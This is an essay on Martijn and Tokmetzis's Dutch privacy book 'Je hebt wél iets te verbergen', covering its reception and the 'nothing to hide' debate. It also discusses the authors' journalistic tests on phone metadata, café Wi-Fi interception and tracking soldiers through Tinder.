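# "Je hebt wél iets te verbergen": Maurits Martijn and Dimitri Tokmetzis's book on privacy and surveillance

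## The book, its authors, its editions and its reception

*Je hebt wél iets te verbergen*, by Maurits Martijn and Dimitri Tokmetzis, is a Dutch non-fiction book about privacy and surveillance. De Correspondent, the Amsterdam news site where both authors worked as reporters, published it in 2016. The title means "You do have something to hide", and the subtitle, *Over het levensbelang van privacy*, means "On the vital importance of privacy". Together they are a reply to the "nothing to hide" argument, which holds that surveillance harms only people who have done something wrong or shameful.

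De Correspondent carries no advertising and depends on its members. More than 18,000 people joined in the crowdfunding campaign before its launch, and by 2024 it had over 65,000 members, according to De Correspondent's *About us*. Since 2014 it has also published its own books, four to six a year. One reason it gave in a WAN-IFRA interview, *Dutch site The Correspondent using books to expand its audience*, is that money that would otherwise go to outside publishers and agents can pay for new journalism. The publisher describes Martijn and Tokmetzis's book as the result of years of investigative and data journalism for the site, so their articles there are the closest guide to the evidence behind it.

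The publisher's jacket text for a later edition opens with a visit to someone's house. According to the text, Facebook knows whom you visited yesterday, the tax authority saw how you got there, Apple tracked how long you stayed, Amazon heard what you said, and Google knew beforehand that you planned to go. The passage is advertising, but it introduces most of the subject's main ideas.

Only the Amazon line concerns what anyone said. Whom you saw and how long you stayed are circumstances. For a phone call or a message, such circumstances are called metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who, when, where and how long, as opposed to its content. Politicians have played down how much metadata reveals. A reader of De Correspondent tested this, and Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, summarised the test as showing that metadata reveals far more than people think. The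 Google line concerns a visit that has not happened yet, so Google would have to infer it. Sorting people into categories from data about them, in order to predict or judge them, is called profiling. A risk profile is a set of traits that an organisation uses to rank people by how likely it thinks they are to commit fraud, default on a loan or offend. Such profiles were already a theme of an earlier book by Tokmetzis, *De digitale schaduw* ("The digital shadow").

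The tax authority looks out of place among four American companies. A tax office does not ordinarily track people's journeys, so if it knows how someone travelled, another body probably recorded the trip for its own reasons. That would be function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

The publisher says that Martijn and Tokmetzis learned to break into smartphones and computers, put hard questions to senior officials and data traders (companies, also called data brokers, that collect or buy personal data and sell it on), and interviewed leading thinkers on privacy and surveillance. Breaking into a phone shows what an intruder could learn from it, but to find out what companies and government agencies do with the data they hold, the authors needed officials and traders to talk. Neither kind of reporting can settle the philosophical question of whether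 a loss of privacy wrongs a person who suffers no visible damage. The publisher also claims that privacy is the most threatened human right of our time, but supporting that would require a comparison with other rights, which the publisher does not make in the jacket text.

### The authors

Tokmetzis, born in 1975, trained as a historian. According to *Dimitri Tokmetzis*, a biography by the investigative journalism fund Journalismfund, he began his degree at Utrecht University in 1994, specialised in international relations, and became a reporter for regional newspapers in 2001. From 2006 to 2011 he did investigative work for the newspaper NRC Handelsblad and the news agency ANP. He also wrote for several other papers and was editor-in-chief of the blog Sargasso. In 2012 he won recognition for articles on how smartphones invade their users' privacy, and a year later he joined De Correspondent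 as a data journalist and specialist in freedom-of-information requests. The biography lists *De digitale schaduw* as his 2016 book, apparently a mix-up with the book he wrote with Martijn.

Martijn covered technology and surveillance at De Correspondent, and Tokmetzis covered the security industry. PressThink's *De Correspondent’s full-time writers and their beats* reproduces the short mission statement each correspondent wrote. Martijn's is "Exposing that which is unseen". Tokmetzis wanted to show people how their privacy was under threat and "why everyone has something to hide", a phrase that echoes the book's title. He said his next step was to research alternatives.

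Martijn also became deputy editor, according to a biography on the site's English-language sister, The Correspondent's *Maurits Martijn*. He may no longer hold that post. The biography is some years old, since a December 2020 headline in NL Times' *De Correspondent* announced that the English version would shut down.

In 2017 Tokmetzis was part of a team of 22 journalists from eleven European countries who investigated the European security sector under the title "Security for Sale". He then wrote for De Correspondent about new extremist movements in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe. By then he had switched from an Android phone to an iPhone, hoping to leave fewer digital traces, and he called it his "fascismephone" when he used it for research on extremists. Since 2021 he has worked for Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative journalism site.

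Tokmetzis has continued to work on the subject of the 2016 book. In *Tinderende militairen tonen nogmaals aan*, Tokmetzis (2024) argued that soldiers' use of the dating app Tinder shows again that privacy and security are not opposed. For 2025–2026 he holds a journalist-in-residence fellowship at NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, where he is working on a book about satellites, "Above our heads". The outline in NetIAS's *Dimitri Tokmetzis* describes a global surveillance machine that most people never think about, although it increasingly affects bread prices, who gets bombed and who can take out insurance. He plans to follow spy satellites, reconstruct how they and other systems track people, and examine how technology billionaires are taking over space.

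In that outline, Tokmetzis now asks who benefits from seeing everything, and what everyone else loses by being seen, in "a world where privacy is impossible". That phrase fits awkwardly with the 2016 subtitle, which calls privacy vital, though privacy can be both vital and already lost. A reader who accepts that privacy is impossible has less reason to change the settings on a phone and more reason to ask who owns the satellites. The question has therefore moved from what individuals give away to who has the power to watch them.

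### The new edition and the English title

The jacket text that mentions the visit and the five watchers comes from what the publisher calls a "nieuwe editie" of the authors' bestseller. Dutch public libraries lend this edition as a digital audiobook, and the subscription service Nextory also offers it, but neither gives a year for the revision. The earliest listener comment on Nextory is dated 25 November 2023, so the new edition was most likely out by then. The publisher advertises no particular additions or corrections, so it is unclear how many of their 2016 examples the authors replaced, which matters for one of the criticisms below.

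*Je hebt wél iets te verbergen* was not on De Correspondent's list of all its book translations as of July 2024. The list covered seven titles, from Bregman's *Humankind*, which has appeared in 46 languages, to Jelmer Mommers's climate book, which came out in translation only in Britain and the United States. De Correspondent employed its own staff to sell translation rights, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight.

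English translations of the title differ. The Correspondent gave it as "You must have something to hide". Bits of Freedom's *Voorwoord*, the preface to its 2016 annual report, has "Yes you DO have something to hide", which is clumsier but closer to the Dutch. The word *wél* contradicts a denial, in this case somebody's claim that they have nothing to hide. "You must have something to hide" loses this contradiction and can even sound like a suspicious official talking to a suspect, which is nearly the reverse of what Martijn and Tokmetzis meant. "You Do Have Something to Hide" keeps the contradiction and is the best short form, but it is not the title of any English book they have published.

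### Reception

André Reinink reviewed the book in 2016 for *SoftwareBus*, the magazine of the Dutch computer club CompUsers. He mentioned it again briefly in *Onder permanent toezicht* (2024), his review of a newer book by Huib Modderkolk, an investigative journalist at the newspaper de Volkskrant. Reinink thought that the examples in Martijn and Tokmetzis's book had perhaps dated a little, but that its theme was still current and might have become more so. He recommended Modderkolk's book because it more or less supplements and deepens theirs.

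Reinink retells a story from Modderkolk that helps explain why the theme might have gained force. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD wanted to know more about who passed through Schiphol airport, and its work led to TRIP, a system that combines airlines' passenger lists with data from passport scans. It can pick out a traveller who lands and flies home an hour later, or a group that books together and then splits up. The United Nations acquired the rights and renamed the system GoTravel, and it has since gone to countries including Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Sudan. Reinink notes that the data can include details as personal as sexual preference. Even passengers with nothing to hide from the Dutch authorities may have good reason to keep such details from some of the other countries that received the system.

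His remark about dated examples seems to apply to the book he reviewed in 2016, since he does not mention a new edition. A test of what data a phone shared in 2016 is a poor guide to what a phone shares now, because makers change their software every year, but the reasons for caring who receives the data do not go out of date in the same way.

The few listener comments on Nextory are anonymous and deserve little weight, but the one hostile comment is specific. In December 2024 a listener wrote that most of the material was already fairly well known, that it leaned too much on the United States, and that a jibe at the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, made no sense. The first complaint may be partly due to the book's age, since much that needed explaining in 2016 had become common knowledge eight years later, and this listener had the new edition. The complaint about the United States is harder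 to explain by age, and it matters because American evidence may apply less well to Dutch readers, who live under different privacy law. Two other listeners were enthusiastic, and one wanted to make the book compulsory for every politician.

According to Bits of Freedom, the book was number one on the non-fiction bestseller lists for weeks. The group campaigns for the same cause as the authors and was plainly delighted that they had "even managed to write a bestseller about privacy", but chart positions are public record, so it is unlikely to have invented the claim. The book also had a receptive public. Bits of Freedom called 2016 the year in which privacy went mainstream in the Netherlands, as Oliver Stone's film about Edward Snowden reached a general audience, the public broadcaster NPO held a series of "Privacy Weeks", and WhatsApp began to encrypt all its users' messages.

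Martijn and Tokmetzis also had a loyal readership. Each had more than 15,000 followers on De Correspondent's site, according to PressThink, and the publisher's policy was to let its most faithful readers order books in advance. De Correspondent reported to WAN-IFRA a total of more than 15,000 copies in Dutch for its first book, *Utopia for Realists*, so a following of that size could make a real difference to a launch. The weeks at number one show that many people wanted Martijn and Tokmetzis's book, but they are weaker evidence that it reached, let alone persuaded, people who thought they had nothing to hide. Neither Bits of Freedom nor The Correspondent gives a number of copies.

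The publisher mentions "various journalistic prizes" alongside the book, but Martijn and Tokmetzis won those for their journalism rather than for the book. In 2016 Martijn received two awards for investigative reporting, De Loep and the VOJN award, both for the "Operation Armchair" article. The book did not make the shortlist for the Brusse Prize, a Dutch award for journalistic books. Groen, Bahara and van Exter (2017), in *Juryrapport Brusseprijs 2017*, report that they received 182 books, read 106 and nominated five, and that the prize went to Frank Westerman for a book on whether words can counter terrorism. They do not list the other entries, so it is unclear whether De Correspondent submitted this one. They regretted that so few entries dealt with current affairs, and found that most authors had passed over several subjects, including technology.

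The praise on the jacket is the weakest evidence of the book's reception, since the publisher chose the quotations. Alexander Klöpping, a technology entrepreneur, calls the book "absolutely world-class". The other endorsement, "impressive", is from Huib Modderkolk, who reports on intelligence services and privacy himself. He is well placed to judge the reporting, but he is also a colleague on the same beat.

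## The argument against "nothing to hide"

The "nothing to hide" argument is older than the computer. In 1917 the American novelist Upton Sinclair recalled complaining that someone was opening his mail. A government official replied, with a bland smile, that if he had nothing to hide he had nothing to fear. In this short form the argument is easy to rebut, because honest people also draw the curtains. A more careful version allows them their curtains and compares costs with benefits:

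1. Only people who have done something wrong have a strong reason to conceal information from the authorities.
2. Honest people lose little when a few officials, or only computers, process their data.
3. Society gains a good deal of security, because surveillance exposes people who mean harm.
4. Therefore society should accept the surveillance.

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, set out a similar version of the argument in order to attack it in his 2007 essay *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*. Someone can hate being watched in the bath and still not care whether a government computer scans their bank transfers. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to show that the loss is larger than it looks or that the gain is smaller.

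Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote the best-known scholarly defence of the premise about concealment. In his 1978 essay *The Right of Privacy*, he argued that people who ask for privacy often want to hide discreditable facts from others who would treat them differently if they knew. He compared them to sellers who hide the defects in their goods. An employer who does not know about an applicant's criminal record may make a bad hire, so on this view privacy can harm others. But Posner did want to restrict eavesdropping, because people who fear a listener talk less freely. By that reasoning, surveillance can harm honest people even when it uncovers nothing.

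### Martijn and Tokmetzis's replies

In their book's title, Martijn and Tokmetzis reject the idea that only wrongdoers have a reason to conceal things. In *How your innocent smartphone passes on almost your entire life*, an article for De Correspondent, Tokmetzis described a volunteer, Ton Siedsma, who let him publish what a week of metadata revealed. Siedsma withheld only the nature of a group of people he e-mailed, because it was personal. A defender of the "nothing to hide" argument could answer that Siedsma was hiding this from tens of thousands of readers and might not have minded if one official knew. So the title is true, but it does not refute the careful version of the argument, whose defenders already accept that everyone has secrets.

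Profiling is a more serious difficulty. In his earlier book *De digitale schaduw*, Tokmetzis warned that people stand to lose freedom of choice and equal chances in life as well as privacy. According to its jacket text, the category an organisation puts people in affects how closely they are watched, whether they may enter certain places, what insurance they can buy and whether they get a mortgage. This contradicts the premise that honest people lose little, because a person with a spotless record can be treated worse because of what others in the same category have done. Posner's followers can answer that accurate profiles also help honest people, who would otherwise pay higher premiums to cover bad risks. The strength of that reply depends on how often profiles are wrong and whom the errors harm.

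Whoever draws up the profile also decides what looks suspicious. *To have or not to have* (Kift, 2013), an essay on mass surveillance, gives an American example. Michele Catalano, of Suffolk County in New York State, had searched online for a pressure cooker, and her husband had searched for a backpack. Bombers have used both, and officers came to the house to ask whether the family owned a pressure cooker. Kift attributes the visit to monitoring of Google searches, but the police said that the husband's former employer had reported searches on a work computer. The case is therefore poor evidence about intelligence agencies, but it shows how two innocent facts can look suspicious to a stranger who combines them. The harm was modest, since the officers left after asking their questions.

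Function creep can also make the loss larger than it looks. A phone company needs to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call. When Tokmetzis wrote his smartphone article, Dutch law required providers to keep such metadata for at least six months, and he reported that police and intelligence agencies could easily obtain it. The premise that honest people lose little depends on few people seeing their data and those people behaving well. In practice, a customer has to trust people who had no part in the original transaction, including future officials.

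Someone who gives up their own privacy can also expose people who have not consented. Siedsma had agreed to the analysis but his contacts had not, so Tokmetzis and his fellow analysts decided not to trace the owners of unknown phone numbers. This precaution implies that privacy is partly a shared good. The jacket text of the new edition of the 2016 book also mentions drastic consequences "for all of us" but does not specify them.

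Security measures burden some honest people much more than others. In *En toch is onze democratie springlevend*, the technology journalist Bart de Koning recalled that most Dutch people calmly accepted the measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought the white majority could stay calm because the police mainly searched, pulled over and checked the identification of people from ethnic minorities. Bits of Freedom's *During World War II, we did have something to hide* (2015), the text of a lecture, describes a similar pattern. The speaker was teaching at a school in the Bijlmer, a district of Amsterdam, when compulsory identification came in, and noticed that police regularly asked black pupils for their papers but never asked white ones. These are impressions rather than counts. If they are right, someone who claims to have nothing to hide may mostly be describing how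 the authorities treat people like him.

The premise about security is also open to challenge. A soldier whose Tinder profile gives away his base, the subject of a 2024 article by Tokmetzis, loses both privacy and security. De Koning describes a measure that reduced privacy and brought little benefit. From 2009 Dutch passports had to contain digital fingerprints, although nobody had established how many people were passing through Schiphol on someone else's passport. In 2017 the authorities admitted that, for technical reasons, they could not check the fingerprints there. Surveillance may still work in other cases, but this failure shows why the "nothing to hide" argument needs evidence that a measure improves security.

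### Where Solove differs

Solove's main objection is that the argument wrongly equates privacy with secrecy, as if the only possible harm were someone discovering a hidden fact. In 2006 he had sorted privacy violations into four groups, which Kift lists as invasion, collection, processing and dissemination. Processing can harm people who have no secrets. An agency may combine harmless facts into a misleading picture, act on an error, or refuse to let people see and correct their own file. Solove prefers to compare the problem to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court prosecutes a man who cannot find out the charge. He thinks Orwell's Big Brother, who watches everyone, captures only part of the problem.

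The title of Martijn and Tokmetzis's book, "You do have something to hide", answers the argument on its own terms and so accepts that privacy is about hiding. Solove warned that a direct answer of this kind can limit the debate to a narrow idea of privacy. The title gives no reason to care about privacy to a reader who can find nothing she would mind an official knowing. Solove's account still does, because an agency can misjudge her on the basis of facts she never wanted to hide.

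Tokmetzis's writing on profiles is much closer to Solove's argument than the book's title is, because the harm he describes comes from data processing. It also covers insurers and lenders, while Solove's essay is mainly about American government programmes. Solove values privacy largely for what it does for society, so he objects to weighing one person's secret against everyone's safety. The Dutch book's publisher instead emphasises the individual by calling privacy a human right.

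None of this shows that Martijn and Tokmetzis took anything from Solove, but his essay had Dutch readers well before 2016. SirDice (2007), in *Ik heb toch niets te verbergen?*, recommended it on a Dutch security forum and posted the abstract. An anonymous reader there found the reasoning very weak because it left out trust, reasonable suspicion and conditions on handing over data. This criticism of Solove is harsh, but the "nothing to hide" argument leaves out the same things. Even if the benefits of some surveillance outweigh its harms, it does not follow that everyone should be under it. Watching only people under reasonable suspicion might bring most of the security while harming everyone else much less.

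### The Amsterdam population register

The gravest Dutch example of data being put to a new use comes from the Second World War. Amsterdam kept a population register for ordinary administration, and it recorded residents' religion. After the invasion of 1940, the register became useful to the German occupiers. It contained the details of 70,000 Jews, according to Bits of Freedom, and officials could check identity cards against it. Jews had to carry cards marked with a large J. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* explains that members of a group that forged identity cards attacked the register in 1943 because checks against it could expose forgeries.

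On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine of them, dressed as police officers, overpowered the guards, threw the papers on the floor, poured a flammable liquid over them and set off explosives. Firefighters who sympathised with the resistance deliberately arrived late, then used extra water to ruin papers the fire had missed. But the cards were packed so tightly that only about 15 per cent of the documents burned, and the water made a few thousand more illegible. The Germans executed twelve members of the group that July.

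A Jewish resident who told a registry clerk her religion in 1935 had nothing to hide from him, and she did nothing wrong afterwards. Her answer became dangerous because other people took over the government, and by then she could not withdraw it. So whether someone has something to hide depends partly on who holds the data, which can change even if the person does nothing differently. The resistance could not repair the damage later, because deportations had been under way since July 1942 and most of the register survived the fire.

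However, the occupiers created part of the information themselves when they ordered Jews to register in January 1941, so this was not simply a case of a harmless file falling into the wrong hands. Historians see this thorough registration as an important reason why about three quarters of Dutch Jews were murdered, an unusually high share for western Europe. Officials who followed orders also made persecution easier, whereas in some other occupied territories nobody carried out the order to draw up lists.

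The example also does not show how likely such an abuse is today. Bits of Freedom acknowledges that comparisons with the Nazis are poor form in debate, and in its lecture it uses the register to discuss databases without equating any living politician with Hitler. Some changes since 1943 make abuse harder, while others make it easier. Courts now offer some protection. In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the directive behind the Dutch law on keeping metadata. But surveillance now takes much less labour. De Koning points out that the East German Stasi needed tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of thousands of informants, while a modern intelligence service can tap a few data centres. A hostile government would find surveillance easier than its predecessors did, and court rulings would stop it only if it obeyed them.

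*'Nie wieder' also means*, a Dutch commentary that also opposes the phrase "I have nothing to hide", argues from the war that there should never again be registers that become dangerous in the wrong hands. Taken literally, that would rule out most tax and medical records. The register supports a more modest lesson, that an administration should record a sensitive fact, such as religion, only if it needs it, and should delete what it no longer uses, because it may not be able to later.

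### Possible harm and careless behaviour

A defender of surveillance may accept all this and still object that it proves only possible harm, but the same standard then applies to terrorism. An attack is also a remote possibility for any one citizen, and preventing attacks is the main promised benefit of mass surveillance. Anyone who counts that remote risk in favour of collecting data must also count improbable abuses against it, and consider how severe each would be as well as how likely.

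Solove's fellow scholar Ann Bartow made a similar complaint, that his account of privacy lacked dead bodies. He replied that privacy problems often resemble pollution, where many small acts add up to serious damage. The Dutch astronomer Vincent Icke, whom de Koning cites, compares surveillance measures to the threads the Lilliputians used to tie down Gulliver, who could have broken free of a few but not of hundreds. Both comparisons are plausible, but they could excuse a critic from ever producing a victim. At some point the case needs people whom the use of data has hurt, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

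It is harder to explain why people who say they value privacy give their data away so freely. In a 2017 paper, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported an experiment at MIT in which the offer of a free pizza made students much more willing to hand over their friends' real e-mail addresses, even students who had said they cared about privacy. If behaviour reveals what people want, these students seem to have valued privacy less than a pizza.

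The students' willingness to trade data for pizza is weak evidence of how much they value privacy, because they didn't know what they were giving up. They got the pizza at once, while any harm from the data would come later and from a source they might never identify. In NRC Next's *Encroachment on privacy you don't feel* (2013), Corien Prins, a professor of law and technology at Tilburg University, argued that privacy is too abstract to cause much protest, since people feel its loss neither in their stomachs nor in their wallets. The students also gave up their friends' privacy, which was not theirs to trade. Many of the most important cases involve no choice at all, such as the listing of Amsterdam's residents in the population register.

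People's ignorance about surveillance can also weaken the case for privacy. Kift describes a 2012 study she carried out with Hanna Krasnova at Humboldt University in Berlin, in which students worried about their privacy online but could not explain what they feared or where the fear came from. She concludes that people need to understand surveillance better. But a sceptic could conclude from the same study that the worry is not about anything definite, and that surveys which record it overstate how much people care about privacy.

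The philosopher Firmin DeBrabander responds to people's carelessness about privacy by proposing, in *Life After Privacy*, that they stop trying to save it and instead become engaged citizens who contribute to a democratic public sphere (Showler, 2022, *Book Review*). Showler admires the book but asks whether there might be new and better forms of privacy. The proposal also has a practical problem, because citizens who organise against a government often need to do so unobserved. The Amsterdam forgers, for example, were engaged citizens who could not have worked in public.

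## What tests on phones and networks showed

Before their book appeared, Martijn and Tokmetzis had each published a test of what phone data reveals. Tokmetzis collected a week of Ton Siedsma's phone metadata in November 2013, and Martijn visited Amsterdam cafés with a hacker for an article published in English in 2014. It is unclear whether the book includes either test, since the publisher's description of how they learned to hack mentions neither Siedsma nor the cafés.

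### A week of metadata

An app on Siedsma's phone recorded the data from 11 to 18 November. Politicians were then defending the mass collection of such data by the American National Security Agency and other services, arguing that nobody was monitoring the content of people's messages. On its website, the AIVD described the interception of metadata as "a minor infringement ...". To test this, Tokmetzis analysed Siedsma's data himself and gave it to the iMinds research team at Ghent University and to Mike Moolenaar, who owns a security consultancy. The week yielded 15,000 timestamped records. When Siedsma sent an e-mail or visited a website, the analysts could see where he was to within a few metres.

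The analysts worked out that he was a recent graduate in his early twenties and a lawyer at Bits of Freedom, where he dealt mainly with international trade agreements. He had a girlfriend, with whom he exchanged about a hundred WhatsApp messages a day, and a sister who was still studying. He liked cycling and Scandinavian thrillers. One Tuesday he took a call from Hilversum, went home by an unusual route and stopped at the media park there. The analysts suspected that he was a Christian and that he sympathised with the GreenLeft party, but they could not tell whether he lived with his girlfriend.

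How much of this counts as metadata is debatable. The records included the subject lines of Siedsma's e-mails, his search terms and the full addresses of web pages. A subject line is text the sender wrote, and a search for the Gospel of Thomas, one of the clues to Siedsma's religion, shows what he wanted to read about. A defender of the intelligence services could fairly call both content. Times, places and contacts alone would still have shown the analysts his commute, his late working hours, the detour to Hilversum and the circles of people he e-mailed. That is a lot to know about a stranger, though less than the article's full portrait. Tokmetzis would have answered the politicians better by reporting separately what this narrower set of data revealed.

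Siedsma was also more careful than most people. He often used PGP, a program that encrypts the text of an e-mail but normally leaves the sender, recipient and subject readable. This did little to stop the analysts from mapping his work. Moolenaar concluded that he was well informed about what went on at Bits of Freedom, which would matter to an intelligence service choosing whom to watch. That week he and his colleagues were discussing e-mails headed "Van Delden must go", so the AIVD would have learned from these records that campaigners wanted to be rid of the chairman of the committee that supervised it.

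Such records can mislead. Siedsma followed news about hacking and about police action against child pornography rings. Tokmetzis could attribute this to Siedsma's work, which involved studying how police and intelligence agencies investigate crime. An analyst who saw the browsing history but did not know his job might have thought much worse of him.

The most alarming result, access to Siedsma's online accounts, required more than metadata. Earlier that month the software company Adobe had announced the theft of a file with 150 million user names and passwords. The passwords were encrypted, but the hints that users had written for themselves were not. The iMinds analysts saw that several other people had the same password as Siedsma, and those people's hints led them to it. It was the name of his favourite band, and he had also used it for Twitter, Google and Amazon. The analysts could read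 his private messages on Twitter and could have ordered goods in his name, though they did not. His metadata may have helped them find him in the file, but the result is better evidence of the risk of reusing a guessable password than of what phone records reveal.

A single case can rebut a blanket assurance that metadata reveals little, but it cannot show how much a typical person's records reveal or how often analysts guess wrong. Tokmetzis did not count how many of the inferences were correct. He also had no comparison group, such as analysts with only a search engine and Siedsma's name, who might have found his employer within a minute. Siedsma was not a neutral choice of volunteer either. He knew that the app was recording him, and his employer campaigns against mass surveillance and translated Tokmetzis's article into English.

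Tokmetzis called the work child's play compared with what an intelligence agency could do with better tools and data on many more people over a longer time. He is probably right about anyone an agency singles out. His claim is less obvious for everyone else, because three sets of analysts had studied one man, and no agency can give that much attention to a whole population. An agency that relies on software instead would need to know the software's error rate, which a test on one person cannot measure.

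### Strangers in a café

Martijn's companion was Wouter Slotboom, an "ethical hacker" who advises people and companies on security. He carried a small device that could imitate a Wi-Fi network that nearby phones already trusted. In Martijn's account, published by The Correspondent, about 20 phones and laptops joined it in the first café, and roughly as many in the second. The names of networks that a device had used before often showed where its owner had been or was staying. One visitor had been kart-racing and had probably taken a holiday in Spain. Another had passed through Heathrow and was probably staying at a particular Amsterdam hostel.

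In the second café they saw that one customer had the gay dating app Grindr on his phone. They didn't try to find out whose phone it was, although Martijn thought it would have been easy. Both were also surprised to see an app sending a phone's location to a company that sold online advertising.

The best-known result concerns a woman sitting about three metres away. In less than 20 minutes Martijn and Slotboom knew where she was born and had studied, that she was interested in yoga, that she had recently visited Thailand and Laos, and that she looked at a lot of websites about saving a relationship. They got her name from her internet traffic as she used Delicious, a site for sharing bookmarks, and found the rest by searching for her and reading bookmarks that were, in principle, public. The interception let them link a public profile to a person in the room. Martijn still felt like a voyeur,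 understandably, since she had published her bookmarks one at a time and probably did not expect a stranger at the next table to read them together. The relationship websites don't prove that her own relationship was in trouble, since people also look up such things for friends.

In a third café, Slotboom obtained Martijn's logins for his e-mail, his bank, Facebook and DigiD, the Dutch system for identifying oneself to the government. This also took 20 minutes, but Martijn had consented and typed in the details at Slotboom's request. Smithsonian Magazine's *All the Things a Hacker Can Find Out About You* says a hacker could discover the passwords of people around him, which blurs the difference between this agreed test and what Slotboom did to strangers. Slotboom did intercept one stranger's password, which a phone was sending to a server in Russia. Martijn reports no break-in to a stranger's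 bank account.

The strangers had not consented to the test, and Martijn changed their names and erased the data afterwards. Because they did not know about it, they behaved normally, and in that respect the result is more realistic than Siedsma's week. But a few cafés, some of them full of freelancers with laptops, are not a representative sample of the public, and Martijn's success does not show how many cafés contain a real thief. Smithsonian Magazine points out that most do not. Among other figures, Martijn cited 822 million records exposed worldwide in 2013 and more than 37 million victims of attempts to steal data with fake messages or websites. These figures cover data breaches and online fraud of every kind, so they do not show how often people were robbed over café Wi-Fi.

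### What encryption has changed

Martijn ended by vowing never again to join an insecure public network without taking precautions, but that advice is now dated. *Public Wi-Fi Security and the Spread of Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt* (2026), a paper for a leading conference on human-computer interaction, argues that public Wi-Fi is now generally safe and that the blanket warning against it has become a myth. The main reason is the spread of TLS, the encryption behind the padlock symbol in a browser. TLS scrambles what passes between a device and a website and makes the site prove its identity, so a hacker who controls the network can no longer easily read a password or pass off a copy of a bank's page as the real one. Newer phones also generally reveal less before they connect, because they change the address they send out and no longer broadcast the names of most networks they remember.

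A group of current and former security chiefs agreed in *An Open Letter* (2025). They called large-scale compromises through public Wi-Fi "exceedingly rare" and asked journalists, among others, to stop repeating the old warning against using it. Their letter was about ordinary people and small businesses, and made an exception for people at high risk.

De Ruiter writes in *What you need to know about the security of public wifi* that even with encryption, an eavesdropper may still see which website someone visits, though not what they do there. He works for SURF, the Dutch research network, and still recommends avoiding public Wi-Fi, preferably by using a trusted network such as eduroam, on whose website his article appears. Today's encryption would therefore probably hide the woman's name and Martijn's passwords, but it might not hide that a customer was connecting to Grindr, which was the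 sensitive part for that customer.

Encryption would not stop the advertising company in the second café from getting its data, because it protects data only on its way to the recipient, and the company was the recipient. Phone companies and e-mail providers would also still have much of Siedsma's metadata, because they have to know which mast a phone is using and where to deliver a message. WhatsApp's later encryption would not have helped Siedsma either, since Tokmetzis only counted his messages and did not read them. The café test is therefore much more out of date than the metadata test, and a reader worried about privacy today has less to fear from a hacker at the next table than from the companies that run the services on the phone.

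### Soldiers on Tinder

In December 2024, Tokmetzis returned to the question of what phones reveal, with Martijn Reuvers and Sebastiaan Brommersma. In Follow the Money's *Looking for love and sex on Tinder, soldiers endanger national security*, they asked whether outsiders could use Tinder to identify soldiers and follow them. They created three fake accounts, Jacky, Naomi and Daisy, and gave the app false locations near military bases. They gathered more than 100,000 profiles and identified at least 400 soldiers, from countries including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States.

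Many soldiers were easy to identify because they named their unit or job in their profiles, or posed in uniform, and American uniforms usually carry the wearer's surname. LinkedIn, Instagram and other public sources often provided the remaining details, including home addresses. Tinder also shows users roughly how far away other people are, and the reporters could estimate a soldier's location by comparing the distances from several false positions. They did not need a match to do this, and the soldier could not detect it. Over about ten days they followed an American who worked in missile defence from Ramstein air base in Germany to Frankfurt, London and northern Spain, and back to Ramstein. Another American went from Ramstein to Mali and stayed near a former United Nations base. They also tracked a Canadian diplomat on two visits to Ukraine.

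Tinder replied that it had measures to help prevent anyone from distinctly tracking a user through the app, and that it uses positions on a grid instead of precise ones. This does not really contradict the findings. Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven had found that Tinder does mask exact positions, but that an approximate position can be enough where few people live. If an air base is the only thing for miles around, for example, an approximate position is enough to place a soldier there. Karel Dhondt, who led the Leuven study of 15 dating apps, said that other apps in Tinder's corporate group use only a city or neighbourhood, so Tinder could have done the same.

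One of the soldiers, Dennis, who worked at the Dutch air base Volkel, agreed to an interview. He said he wasn't worried that reporters could track him because he had nothing to hide, the classic answer, but he acknowledged the risk to colleagues in sensitive places. Matthijs Koot, a Dutch security consultant, explained that the data could matter even if no individual had a secret, because a sudden rise in app activity at a base could show that an exercise was about to begin. Dennis's data could also help an adversary count the people around him, even if he had nothing to hide himself.

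The armed forces had few rules to deal with this. The German defence ministry let its soldiers use dating apps, and the American one offered only advice. The Dutch ministry banned private phones on missions and at classified locations, but did not answer when the reporters asked whether it actively enforced the ban. It had banned fitness apps from work phones in 2018, after De Correspondent and the investigative group Bellingcat showed that the exercise app Polar revealed soldiers' movements, but it still allowed Tinder on those phones.

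Dutch MPs raised the matter in March 2025, after reports that more than a thousand soldiers were traceable through Strava, another exercise app. One set of questions cited Tokmetzis's analysis of the Tinder findings. In the government's reply, in *De bescherming van persoonsgegevens van militairen op apps* (2025) from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the state secretary for defence, Tuinman, agreed that protecting soldiers' privacy was directly connected to their safety and to national security, as Tokmetzis had argued. But he said that the ministry could not ban apps on private phones, and that it was hard to tell how well its measures worked. In a companion document, the Tweede Kamer's *Het traceren van militairen via fitness-apps* (2025), other MPs asked what had followed the reports on dating and sports apps. Tuinman replied that the ministry had tightened its policy,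 and described its training courses and a fitness app it had built for soldiers. He named no measure aimed specifically at dating apps.

The European Press Prize's *Shortlist 2026* (2026) includes the investigation for the Innovation Award, which went to a Spanish investigation of a skin-cancer algorithm. The European Press Prize's *Jury Report 2026* (2026) includes a comment praising the reporters for constantly considering the safety of the soldiers they had found. They had reason to, because Siedsma could decide what Tokmetzis published about him, but the soldiers did not know that anyone was following them, and the reporters deceived them with false profiles. The reporters say that they monitored nobody for longer than the story required. These methods should make anyone who thinks privacy is vital somewhat uncomfortable, but a test on volunteers could not have shown what soldiers reveal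 when they think nobody is checking.

The Tinder investigation is also better evidence than the earlier tests because it is larger. Four hundred soldiers from several armies are unlikely to all be as unusual as one privacy lawyer. But the figure doesn't show what share of soldiers could be found this way. The reporters searched for military keywords and photographs, so they mostly found people who had advertised their profession, and would have missed a soldier whose profile just showed him on a beach. Nobody knows how many of the 100,000 profiles belonged to soldiers they missed, or how many soldiers at those bases did not use Tinder.

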